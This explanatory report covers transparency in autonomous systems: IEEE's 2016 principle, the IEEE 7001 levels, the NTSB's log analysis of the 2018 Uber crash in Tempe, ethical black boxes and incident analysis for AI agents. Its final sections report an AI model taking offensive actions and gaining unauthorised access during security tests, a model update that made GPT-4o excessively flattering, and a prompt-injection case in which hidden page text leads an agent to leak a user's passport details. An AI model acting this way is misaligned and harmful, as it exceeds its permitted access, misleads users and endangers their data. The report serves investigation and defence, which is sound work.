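# Making autonomous systems transparent enough to discover why they acted

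## What the 2016 IEEE principle asks for

An autonomous system is a robot or program that makes decisions in response to its inputs, with varying amounts of human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis programs. Such a system is transparent if people can find out how and why it did what it did. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) made transparency one of four general principles for autonomous systems. A technical standard, IEEE 7001, was later developed from its passage on transparency, which is less than two pages long.

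The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional body with more than 400,000 members that also writes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi. In April 2016 it started the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems. *Ethically Aligned Standards* (Havens, 2017) says the initiative's purpose was to give technologists a practical guide to the ethical questions these systems raise. More than a hundred people contributed, divided into committees. The General Principles committee had sixteen members and two chairs: Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister and law professor, and Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield later became lead author of a paper on the draft standard, so his writing is a good guide to what the committee meant.

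IEEE published Version 1 as a draft on 13 December 2016 and invited comments until 6 March 2017. It called every proposal a "candidate recommendation" and warned that committee members might not yet agree on the content. It also said the document was neither an IEEE standard nor a code of conduct, so nobody could comply with it or breach it. Winfield, in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), compared it to the requests for comments that led to the Internet's technical rules. The wording of Version 1 matters because later documents reused so much of it.

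### Principle 3 from start to finish

IEEE's *General Principles* poses the principle as a question, how to ensure that autonomous systems are transparent, and begins its answer by defining a transparent system as one where "it is possible to discover how and why the system made a particular decision". The same applies to why a robot acted as it did. Because the definition concerns a particular decision, a general account of how the product works would not satisfy it. The system does not have to explain itself, as long as somebody can find out how and why it made the decision. The definition does not specify who that is, what access they would have, or how much work it would take.

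The committee gave two reasons for wanting this. First, autonomous systems are so complex that users will struggle to understand what they can and cannot do, and a person who misjudges a driverless car or a diagnosis program may get hurt. Second, when many parties have built a system and nobody can see how it works, it is hard to work out who should be held responsible for a failure.

Different people need transparency for different purposes, and the committee expected the level to differ for each. For example, Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that an elderly woman does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it does. The table lists the committee's five groups and its reasons. The care-robot examples are Winfield's, except the one for lawyers, which comes from *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by Winfield and colleagues on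 the draft standard.

| Group | Why the group needs transparency | What that could mean for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | It builds trust, by giving them a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why | The user can ask why the robot just did something and get an intelligible reply |
| Safety certifiers | It opens the system's processes to scrutiny | Technical details of how the robot works, with verified test results |
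| Accident investigators | They have to understand the internal process that led to the accident | Logs of exactly what happened before and during the accident |
| Lawyers, judges, juries and expert witnesses | It informs evidence and decisions at a trial | The investigators' findings, and the maker's quality management records |
| The public | It builds confidence in disruptive technology such as driverless cars | Documentaries and other accessible accounts of how the robot works |

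These reasons can conflict. An investigator needs the true cause, but an explanation that merely sounds good can increase a user's trust. The 2016 text does not warn of this. By 2021 Winfield and colleagues had changed the wording to say that transparency for users both "builds and calibrates" confidence, and in *IEEE P7001* they cited an experiment in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it.

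Principle 3 ends with a single recommendation: develop new standards that describe measurable, testable levels of transparency, so that assessors can judge a system objectively and designers can check their own work. IEEE added three examples of how a builder might supply the transparency:

- for users of care or domestic robots, a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes the robot explain the action it has just taken;
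- for certifiers, access to the algorithms inside the system and to the way the maker verified them;
- for accident investigators, secure storage of sensor readings and internal states, comparable to an aircraft's flight data recorder.

### Where the word "always" comes from

IEEE's 2016 transparency principle, Principle 3, does not contain the word "always", although people often take it to mean that the reason for a decision must always be discoverable. That stricter requirement comes from Principle 1, on human benefit, and applies if a system causes harm: "it must always be possible to discover the root cause". The committee called this traceability and added a pointer to Principle 3.

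Winfield dropped the condition within two months. His February 2017 Robohub post bases the case for transparency on what he called a "radical proposition", that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The official text changed later. The summary of Version 2 at Explore AI Ethics (2017) still phrases the transparency principle as a question, in almost the same words as the year before.

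The First Edition, published in 2019 after both drafts, turned the questions into statements. Transparency is now Principle 5 in its chapter, IEEE's *General Principles*, and reads: "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." (A/IS stands for autonomous and intelligent systems.) Principle 1 no longer includes the sentence about root causes and now calls only for governance frameworks that ensure traceability. The new demand is broader than the old one because it covers every decision, not just harmful ones. It is also softer, because "must" has become "should" and "root cause" has become "basis", which could mean the input data, the rule the system applied, or the reason the rule exists.

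The adjacent Principle 6, on accountability, calls for an "unambiguous rationale" for decisions. The summary list at the front of the chapter has "all decisions", but the principle's heading omits "all". Yet directly below the sentence containing "always", IEEE concedes that a task a system performs non-deterministically "may defy simple explanation". A few pages later, under operator competence, it adds that machine learning systems might not leave a clear record of the steps that led to their current state, and that operators might lack the access or expertise to read such a record where it exists.

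So the principle contains two demands. One is absolute, so a single decision whose basis nobody can discover is a failure. The other, the recommendation for measurable levels, is graded. It lets the required transparency vary by group and allows for cases where little is enough. In *IEEE P7001*, which grades systems from 0 to 5 for each group, Winfield and colleagues wrote that whether a level is adequate depends on the harm that could follow if the system fails. The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took a similar view in a 2016 report that Version 1 lists as further reading. It held that a lack of transparency matters a good deal in medical diagnosis but not when the stakes are as low as in a board game.

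The two demands are compatible up to a point. One can read "always" as requiring that, for any decision, there is something to find and somebody able to find it, and read the levels as describing how much each group receives and in what form. This works as long as more access and effort eventually produce an answer, which depends on what the person asking "why" wants to know.

### Three questions inside "why did it act?"

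Suppose a care robot carrying a cup of tea down a hallway drives into a resident's walking frame, and the resident's daughter asks why. She could be asking any of three things.

Anyone with a good enough record can establish what happened. The robot was moving at half a metre per second and its camera was working. The frame was in view for two seconds, and the robot did not brake.

**Which part of the robot produced the action?** The steering software follows an engineer-written rule to keep going while the obstacle detector reports a clear path. The detector reported a clear path and the software applied the rule correctly, so the collision traces back to the detector. Answering this question requires a record of the messages between the robot's parts as well as its movements.

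**Why did that part give that output?** The answer depends on how the engineers built the detector. If it is a sonar unit with the written rule "report an obstacle when an echo comes back from less than 40 centimetres", an engineer can read the rule, notice that the thin legs of the frame return no echo, and predict that the robot will also hit chair legs. If it is a deep neural network that scored the camera image 97 per cent "clear", it has no written rule for the engineer to read.

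A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers rather than from rules that a person wrote. The image goes in as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. In a simple network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies every number on the list by a separate weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for "clear" and a score for "obstacle". A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many example images, towards values that give the right scores.

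An investigator can print out every weight in the network and every sum it computed on the image of the walking frame, but these numbers do not correspond to things people have words for. A single neuron may respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated concepts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, so there is usually no "walking frame" neuron whose failure to activate would explain the crash. The leading hypothesis is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, drawn as three arrows on a sheet of paper at 120 degrees to one another, with each neuron measuring position along one edge of the sheet. When one concept occurs at a time, the two neurons together identify it, although one of them alone cannot distinguish two of the concepts. When all three occur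 at once, the arrows cancel out and both neurons read zero, as if no concept were present. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that features interfere with each other in complex ways, which makes it hard to predict what a change inside the network will do. Superposition may not fully explain why neurons respond to several concepts, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which this happened even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

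Describing what a network does is much easier than explaining it. An engineer might run the detector on a thousand photographs and find that it misses walking frames in dim light. That is enough for some purposes, such as recalling the robot, but it is what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a behavioural description, a summary of how outputs relate to inputs. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the variables inside the network that produce the output and hold up in experiments that interfere with them.

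The gap between knowing what a system did and knowing why was already familiar in 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, won a game against Lee Sedol with a move so unusual that commentators thought the program had malfunctioned. Everyone could see the move and knew which program had chosen it. But the Science and Technology Committee reported that AlphaGo could not express why it had made the move, and that people could not fully work out its rationale either. In the same report, Winfield urges that investigators be able to inspect the logic of any decision that turns out disastrously wrong.

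The examples in Principle 3 cover the three questions unevenly. Securely stored sensor readings and internal states can show what happened and, if the builder chooses the states well, which part was responsible. Opening the algorithms to certifiers reveals the written rules or, for a neural network, the weights. Only the button is meant to explain why a part gave the output it did, and the committee did not specify how anyone would check that the robot's answer was true.

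### What Version 1 says about black boxes

The General Principles do not address this difficulty. Another committee did so thirty pages later, under the heading "Use of black-box components" in the section on methods for research and design. IEEE wrote there that software developers regularly use components they do not fully understand, and that deep learning is a growing source of them. It said developers will probably be unable, for the foreseeable future, to guarantee that a system behaves as intended in every circumstance. It held the people who design, build, test and use the system responsible for its errors.

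The committee allowed black-box components but told engineers to use them "only with extraordinary caution and ethical care", to assess the risks, and to reduce them where possible. It said technologists should be able to characterise in advance, as far as possible, what their systems will do, but accepted that the work might have to be "more retrospective and mitigation oriented". It too proposed a flight recorder, to learn which computations led to a dangerous result. Where a process is still somewhat opaque, it recommended indirect ways to validate results and detect harm. These recommendations fall well short of "always", although the same document demanded the root cause of every harm.

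The same section describes two ways to narrow the gap. Frank Pasquale, a law professor whom IEEE quotes, argued that even when a computation is too complex to follow, people can find out what data went into it and object if, for instance, a credit score draws on health records. For the care robot, this would mean asking whether the training images included any walking frames. The other way is to make algorithms less effective, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested people will have to choose to do if they want transparency. Others thought that a regulator for algorithms, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, could secure accountability without that sacrifice. Governments could also force the choice, and the committee suggested that a bank might lose its eligibility for some government licences if it cannot give customers a narrative account of how it decided on their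 loans.

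## Setting and checking transparency levels with IEEE 7001

IEEE acted on the 2016 recommendation for measurable, testable levels of transparency by writing a standard, IEEE 7001. According to IEEE (2022), the organisation authorised the project on 7 December 2016, six days before it released Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*. It approved the standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022. Winfield chaired the working group.

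The standard applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs, including systems that learn. Its statement of purpose keeps the absolute requirement that people should always be able to understand how and why a system behaved as it did. Products can't be tested against that requirement, so the working group wrote graded ones. A product can conform to the standard while meeting very few of these.

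The wording of the levels changed during drafting. Winfield and colleagues based *IEEE P7001* on draft D1, from June 2020. For *Mind The Gap* (2024), Schor, Norval and colleagues asked designers about the user levels in draft D3, from August 2021. They reported no significant changes relevant to their work between D3 and the published standard. The user levels below combine the two drafts, and the levels for accident investigators come from D1, as shortened for robots in *IEEE P7001*. Anyone certifying a product should use the exact wording of the published standard, which is free through IEEE's GET programme.

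### What counts as transparency

In IEEE 7001, transparency means that a system, or the people who designed it, gives information to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. For example, a printout of every weight in a care robot's neural network is honest and concerns the causes of the robot's actions, but it is not transparency for the resident's daughter because she cannot understand it.

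The definition mentions designers because Winfield and colleagues considered the technology inseparable from the people and organisations around it. A record of why engineers chose a particular sensor can therefore count towards transparency.

"Honest" excludes false or deceptive information. Without that word, a soothing story about the robot's motives might qualify, since it would be on the right subject and in a form the listener understands. Draft D3 uses "truthful" instead, and Schor and colleagues reproduce the working group's added warning against statements that are technically true but framed so that people misunderstand them. Suppose the maker of the care robot that hit the walking frame reports only that the camera was working at the time. This is true, but it suggests that the robot had detected the frame.

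Explainability is defined more narrowly than transparency, as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. A log that only an engineer can read makes a robot more transparent but not more explainable.

### The levels for users and investigators

Each of the five stakeholder groups has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that is achievable. Levels 1 to 5 each describe a property, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. The working group set level 1 at what one would expect of a well-designed product at the time and deliberately made the higher levels demanding.

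| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | A manual, or other accessible information, on how the system works and what it will do in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (the signals that drive the motors), with dates and times |
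| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that briefly explains the latest action | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function that explains behaviour in a given situation | The log also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context (D1 left this level undefined) | The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log |

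The investigator levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. A maker may meet the user levels independently of one another, for example by supplying the simulation but not the manual, so an assessor reports a list of levels for users but a single number for investigators.

For investigators, levels 3 and 4 add most of what is needed to get from knowing what a robot did to knowing why. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars with simple event recorders, whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why. Recorders like these reach only about level 2.

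The user levels are less reliably ordered by difficulty. The drafters expected each level to be harder to build than the one before, but Schor and colleagues' survey of designers found a different order. Half of the 32 who answered thought level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 35 per cent for level 3, 39 per cent for level 4 and 81 per cent for level 5.

### From risk assessment to finished product

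The standard leaves each company to choose which levels to aim for. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing that choice on an ethical risk assessment, for which the British standard BS 8611 gives a method. A team lists the ways the robot could hurt people, including psychological harm and loss of privacy, and works out how to reduce each risk. McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined this method with another tool, the ethics canvas, in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*.

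The company then writes a System Transparency Specification, stating the levels the product must reach for each group and why. Engineers turn these requirements into features, paperwork and company procedures. Once the product exists, an assessor writes a System Transparency Assessment, which lists the levels it actually reaches, with evidence. Both documents cover the same five groups, so the company can compare them line by line. Where the product falls short, the company has to change it or justify a lower requirement.

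In practice the order is looser. In one of the two fictional worked examples in *IEEE P7001*, a company called nextVac writes its specification before the risk assessment. nextVac makes household robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. It visits some of them, drafts the specification and an initial design, assesses the risks of that design, and repeats the process until the result is feasible and safe.

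The other example is an assessment of RoboTED, a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on a remote server, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment had found that people could trip over it, its batteries could overheat, hackers could get in, and a child could become addicted to it or come to believe that it cared for them. It also found that the toy had no event log, which made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder.

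| Group | Levels nextVac's cleaner must reach | Levels RoboTED reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| The public | 1 and 2: it is plainly a machine, shows by lights and sounds what it is doing, and has physical cues to where its sensors are; the company publishes what data it stores | 1: it announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
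| Safety certifiers | 3: safety certification, a description of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot | 2: certification under the European standard for electric toys, and a description of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions | 2: a log of sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all of these | 2: an ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

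nextVac also has to explain why it stopped where it did. It does without the "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It does without a log of reasons because the robot does not learn. These are sensible arguments, and a reviewer can challenge them, which is much of the value of writing them down.

But the specification has problems. Investigator level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, and in the same paper Winfield and colleagues say that no such standard yet existed for robots in general. nextVac also promises that its log will contain no personal data, but level 3 includes level 1, which requires recording the robot's surroundings for playback. In a hospital corridor, those recordings would mostly show patients and staff. The company could perhaps use a laser scanner, which picks up shapes but not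 faces, though this would give an investigator less information.

### Taking RoboTED from level 2 to level 4

Suppose the risk assessment had concluded that investigators need level 4, because a small child cannot give a reliable account of what a toy did. RoboTED would then be two levels short. The other groups' requirements would not change, since the groups are independent of each other.

Say a child calls the bear, and it crawls off the bed and lands on her baby brother. The existing log contains the microphone sound, the recognised command and the motor signals. To reach level 3, the maker must put the log into a standard format, if a suitable one exists, and add an entry for the decision, such as "go to the child". To reach level 4, the maker must also add the reason, which is that the bear heard its name, matched the face to its owner, and had no reading that indicated an edge. If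 engineers wrote the rules for crawling, the software can record which rule applied and the values that triggered it. They would have to build this recording into the control system, because a robot's programming interface does not normally give access to such internal processes.

The chatbot's behaviour is harder to explain. If RoboTED tells the child to keep a secret from her parents, the maker can log the words sent to the server, the reply, and the version of the model that produced it. This is a good record of what happened, but it does not include the reason for the reply. The maker could also have the chatbot describe its motives and store the description, but nobody would know whether it was true.

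One solution is to let written rules make the high-level decisions, such as whether to discuss a subject or call a parent, and leave only the phrasing to the chatbot. The log could then record the real reason for each decision, although not for each choice of words. Otherwise, the assessment should rate RoboTED at level 3 and include an explanation. Keeping a fuller log also carries a risk, because it would store more of the child's voice and face in a toy whose weak security was already listed as a hazard.

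### How much a level proves

IEEE 7001 is easy to comply with. A system needs only level 1 for one group, and level 1 for users is a manual, which Winfield and colleagues expected practically every robot to have already. They respond that nobody should simply call a product "compliant" and that the maker should publish the full list of levels. That is a fair answer for experts, but a customer who sees "conforms to IEEE 7001" on a box will not know to ask for the list.

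A second complaint is that the standard gives no advice on how to build any of the features. IEEE acknowledges this and describes 7001 as an umbrella standard that might lead to standards for particular fields. Winfield and colleagues concede the limitation but argue that the standard's strength is its two procedures, specification and assessment.

Designers were not so sure that they could apply the standard. In late 2021, Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 of them, giving each a scenario from the standard's appendices (video moderation or credit scoring) and one of user levels 1 to 3. Only four found the level appropriate to the scenario, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not. Some objected that the information would not be useful enough, for example because a rejected loan applicant needs to know what to do next. A software engineer with 30 years' experience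 raised a more damaging objection to level 1. He said he could not answer yes or no to whether he had provided "accessible information", because nothing specified who the users were or what they needed to know. If two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system meets the easiest level, that level is not very testable.

The sample was small and came largely from the lead author's network, mostly in France and elsewhere in Europe, and few interviewees were native English speakers. They also saw only short extracts of the standard. Still, they are the kind of people who would have to use the standard.

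Some levels also required techniques that were not ready. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues wrote that the "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics, as were the more demanding checks on systems that learn. They defended including both, arguing that an assessment is useful precisely when it exposes a gap. They left open whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does.

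Since then, language models have made it easy to build a system that answers "why did you do that?" in fluent English. This exposes a weakness in the test. The assessor can tick level 3 after pressing the button and getting an explanation, which shows that the robot has an explanation function but not that its explanations are true. The care robot might say that it hit the walking frame because it was hurrying to deliver the tea, when its detector had reported a clear path. Under the definition, a false answer is not transparency, but pressing the button will not reveal that the answer is false. If engineers wrote the rules, the assessor can compare the answer with the rule that applied, but with a neural network, somebody has to run experiments on the network itself.

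### When transparency does harm

A true explanation can still leave people too confident. Winfield and colleagues cite an experiment on over-confidence, published by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in 2020, in which the participants were data scientists, so expertise evidently does not prevent the problem. Winfield and colleagues add that over-confidence may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves.

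But more information does not always raise trust. Schor and colleagues cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec in which too much information eroded people's trust in an algorithmic interface. Makers should want users to rely on the robot when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The levels do not capture whether an explanation has that effect, so the maker would have to watch people use it to find out. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence as an open problem and offer no solution. The later warning against misleading framing helps a little, though a well-framed explanation could also make users over-confident.

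Transparency can also compromise privacy. If a parent asks RoboTED why it said something, an honest answer might repeat what the child told it in confidence. Transparency conflicts with security too, because keeping a system's workings secret is often the first line of defence. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) likewise treats transparency as at odds with some security concerns. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future standards require recorders in robots, but warns that they give attackers one more place to steal data from.

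The working group replies that a company should choose its levels in light of the ethical risk assessment and tie both transparency documents to established information security standards. A maker can disclose how it protects data without disclosing the data. In one of the draft's scenarios, an assessor verifies that a medical system encrypts patient information and shows it only to a limited list of providers. This approach handles many cases, but not the RoboTED one, where the private information is itself the explanation and somebody has to decide who may ask for it.

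### Use since publication

IEEE lists 7001 as an active standard but shows no current working group projects to revise it or adapt it to a particular field. Winfield and colleagues had hoped for versions for areas such as driverless cars and healthcare, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, and saw these as one sign of success. IEEE has been working on explainability separately. It has a 2024 guide to the architecture of explainable AI, IEEE 2894, and a project, P2976, to set out what a system must do to be recognised as explainable.

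The other sign of success was meant to be use on real systems, but there is little public evidence of that. Researchers still cite the standard, as in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), and IEEE presents it as a complement to its ethics certification work, which includes CertifAIEd, a programme that covers transparency. But the nextVac and RoboTED examples are invented, and a company will struggle to find a published assessment of a commercial product to copy.

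Two international documents from 2025 fill in some of what IEEE 7001 leaves out. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, including what each element means and how it is relevant to different stakeholders. It is now also a European standard with identical text. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers the objectives of explainability and approaches to achieving it in machine learning models and AI systems.

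## Recording enough to investigate an action afterwards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's logs and the video from its cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) illustrates how much investigators can learn from such records.

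### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car first detected the woman with radar, 5.6 seconds before it hit her, and then with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labeled every object and used the label to predict where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
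| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
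| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

For about four seconds the car did not try to avoid the woman, because the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. The NTSB found that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

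Uber's engineers had built in the one-second pause before braking so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, although nothing alerted her when the pause began. Uber said it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

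Investigators needed both the log and an account of the design to work this out. The log showed the labels changing, but only someone who knew the design could tell that each change erased the woman's history.

Recording the software's plans also prevented a false conclusion. The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact because the software had decided, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. Anyone who had only the speeds would probably think the car was braking for the woman.

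The timeline gives each label but not why the software chose "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another. In the terms of IEEE 7001, the log included high-level decisions but not all the reasons for them. A slight communication delay also left it unclear whether the car had started its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

A separate camera pointing into the car showed why the operator reacted so late, which the driving software's log could not explain. The video showed her putting her phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and then looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up again until one second before. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed.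 Investigators had to examine the company's policies, training and supervision to assess that culture, because the car's sensors could not measure it.

The logs also could not show whether a different design would have saved the woman. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with this braking active, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

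### An ethical black box for robots

A care robot or a toy is unlikely to have a test car's recording equipment. Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed giving robots the equivalent of a flight recorder, which they call an ethical black box. It stores sensor readings, the signals to and from the motors, and the control software's decisions, with the time of each. Because memory is limited, a recorder of this kind normally overwrites its oldest data once it is full. The data from an accident will survive if somebody notices the accident quickly and stops the recording.

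*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a recorder in a staged accident. In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played warehouse staff. One, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton that helps the wearer lift heavy boxes. In the scenario, Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls in the scuffle and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the suit's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a colleague later finds him unconscious after a box has hit him in the face.

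The organisers told the volunteers only about their own parts, except for Paul, who had to know the whole plan for his safety. None of them had lines to learn. Two other volunteers arrived afterwards to investigate, knowing the type of robot involved but nothing about the scenario. They inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and the manufacturer's representative, and then read the log.

The recorder took 12 values once a second:

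- readings from muscle sensors on the biceps and triceps of both arms (four values);
- the decision signals that activate the left and right elbow motors (two values);
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow (six values).

On the day, a minor fault stopped the recorder from receiving data from the muscle sensors, but this hardly mattered for Paul's accident. Every value in the log went to zero when he fell, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, as the organisers had arranged. A broken link to the recorder could also have produced the zeros. But Paul said that the suit had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the suit was stiff, so a power failure fits the evidence better. The log could not show why the power failed because its 12 values did not include the battery's voltage.

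The missing data mattered much more for the scuffle. The log recorded no arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike. But without the muscle readings, the investigators had only low confidence in this, and they never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

A missing channel is especially harmful when investigators need to know whether somebody did something, because missing data looks much like inaction. The recorder should therefore log its own condition too, so that "the sensor read zero" and "the sensor was not working" are different entries. Winfield and colleagues' investigators made a related recommendation that the exoskeleton warn its wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

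Designers need to choose the sampling rate just as carefully. A shove can begin and end within a second, so a recorder that takes one reading a second might miss it even with every sensor working. At that rate, the Tempe log would have held five or six readings between the first detection and the impact, and would have missed many of the changes of label. Limited storage doesn't justify a low rate on a machine like the exoskeleton, since 12 values a second make about a million numbers a day, which fit in a few megabytes. Video takes up far more space.

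This was one staged accident, and the organisers had chosen its cause. It is still useful evidence because the loss of sensor data was a real, unplanned fault.

### What to record about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. If an agent sends money to the wrong person, investigators may have no motor signal or video to examine, and the causes may lie in text the agent read a moment earlier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to such cases, and divides the possible causes into three kinds.

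System factors are choices made in development, which stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools). Even the developer can have trouble identifying which of these caused a problem. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

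Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page with false or malicious content. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent did next. It may have overlooked or misunderstood something, chosen badly, or carried out a good choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

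An investigator can test these possibilities only if the records exist. The recommendations distinguish between information that should go into every incident report and information that developers and companies deploying agents should keep for investigators who ask.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers for the session, the anonymised user and the component |
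| System | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the random seed, which help to repeat a run | Documentation of the design, training, tests and safety measures, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements, and the user data it collects | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

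The model's inputs and outputs include its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, though whether that text can be trusted is a separate question.

### Tracing a leak to its cause

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels. One of the pages it opens contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport details to a stranger, and the agent follows them. This attack is called a prompt injection. The malicious page only partly explains what happened, because other agents might have read the same page and ignored the instructions. Investigators therefore need a separate record for each possible cause.

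| Possible cause | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The page contained the instruction | The page exactly as the agent received it, since the live page may have changed |
| A filter in the scaffolding missed it | The filter's input and its verdict |
| A recent update made the agent easier to fool | The change log, and a rerun on the previous version |
| The agent had access to data it did not need | The permissions and credentials it held at the time |
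| The user had unintentionally authorised it | The user's full request |
| The model took the hidden text for a request from the user | The chain of thought, supported by reruns with the text altered |

Several of these may be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. The record of the page shows that the instruction was present, but doesn't prove that it caused the leak. To confirm that, investigators should run the same version of the agent with and without the text, repeating each run several times because a model's output can vary at random.

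Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment of this sort on incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Its belief that it was in a simulation was an obvious possible explanation for its actions. Anthropic edited one recorded transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so the mistaken belief could not fully explain its behaviour in that case.

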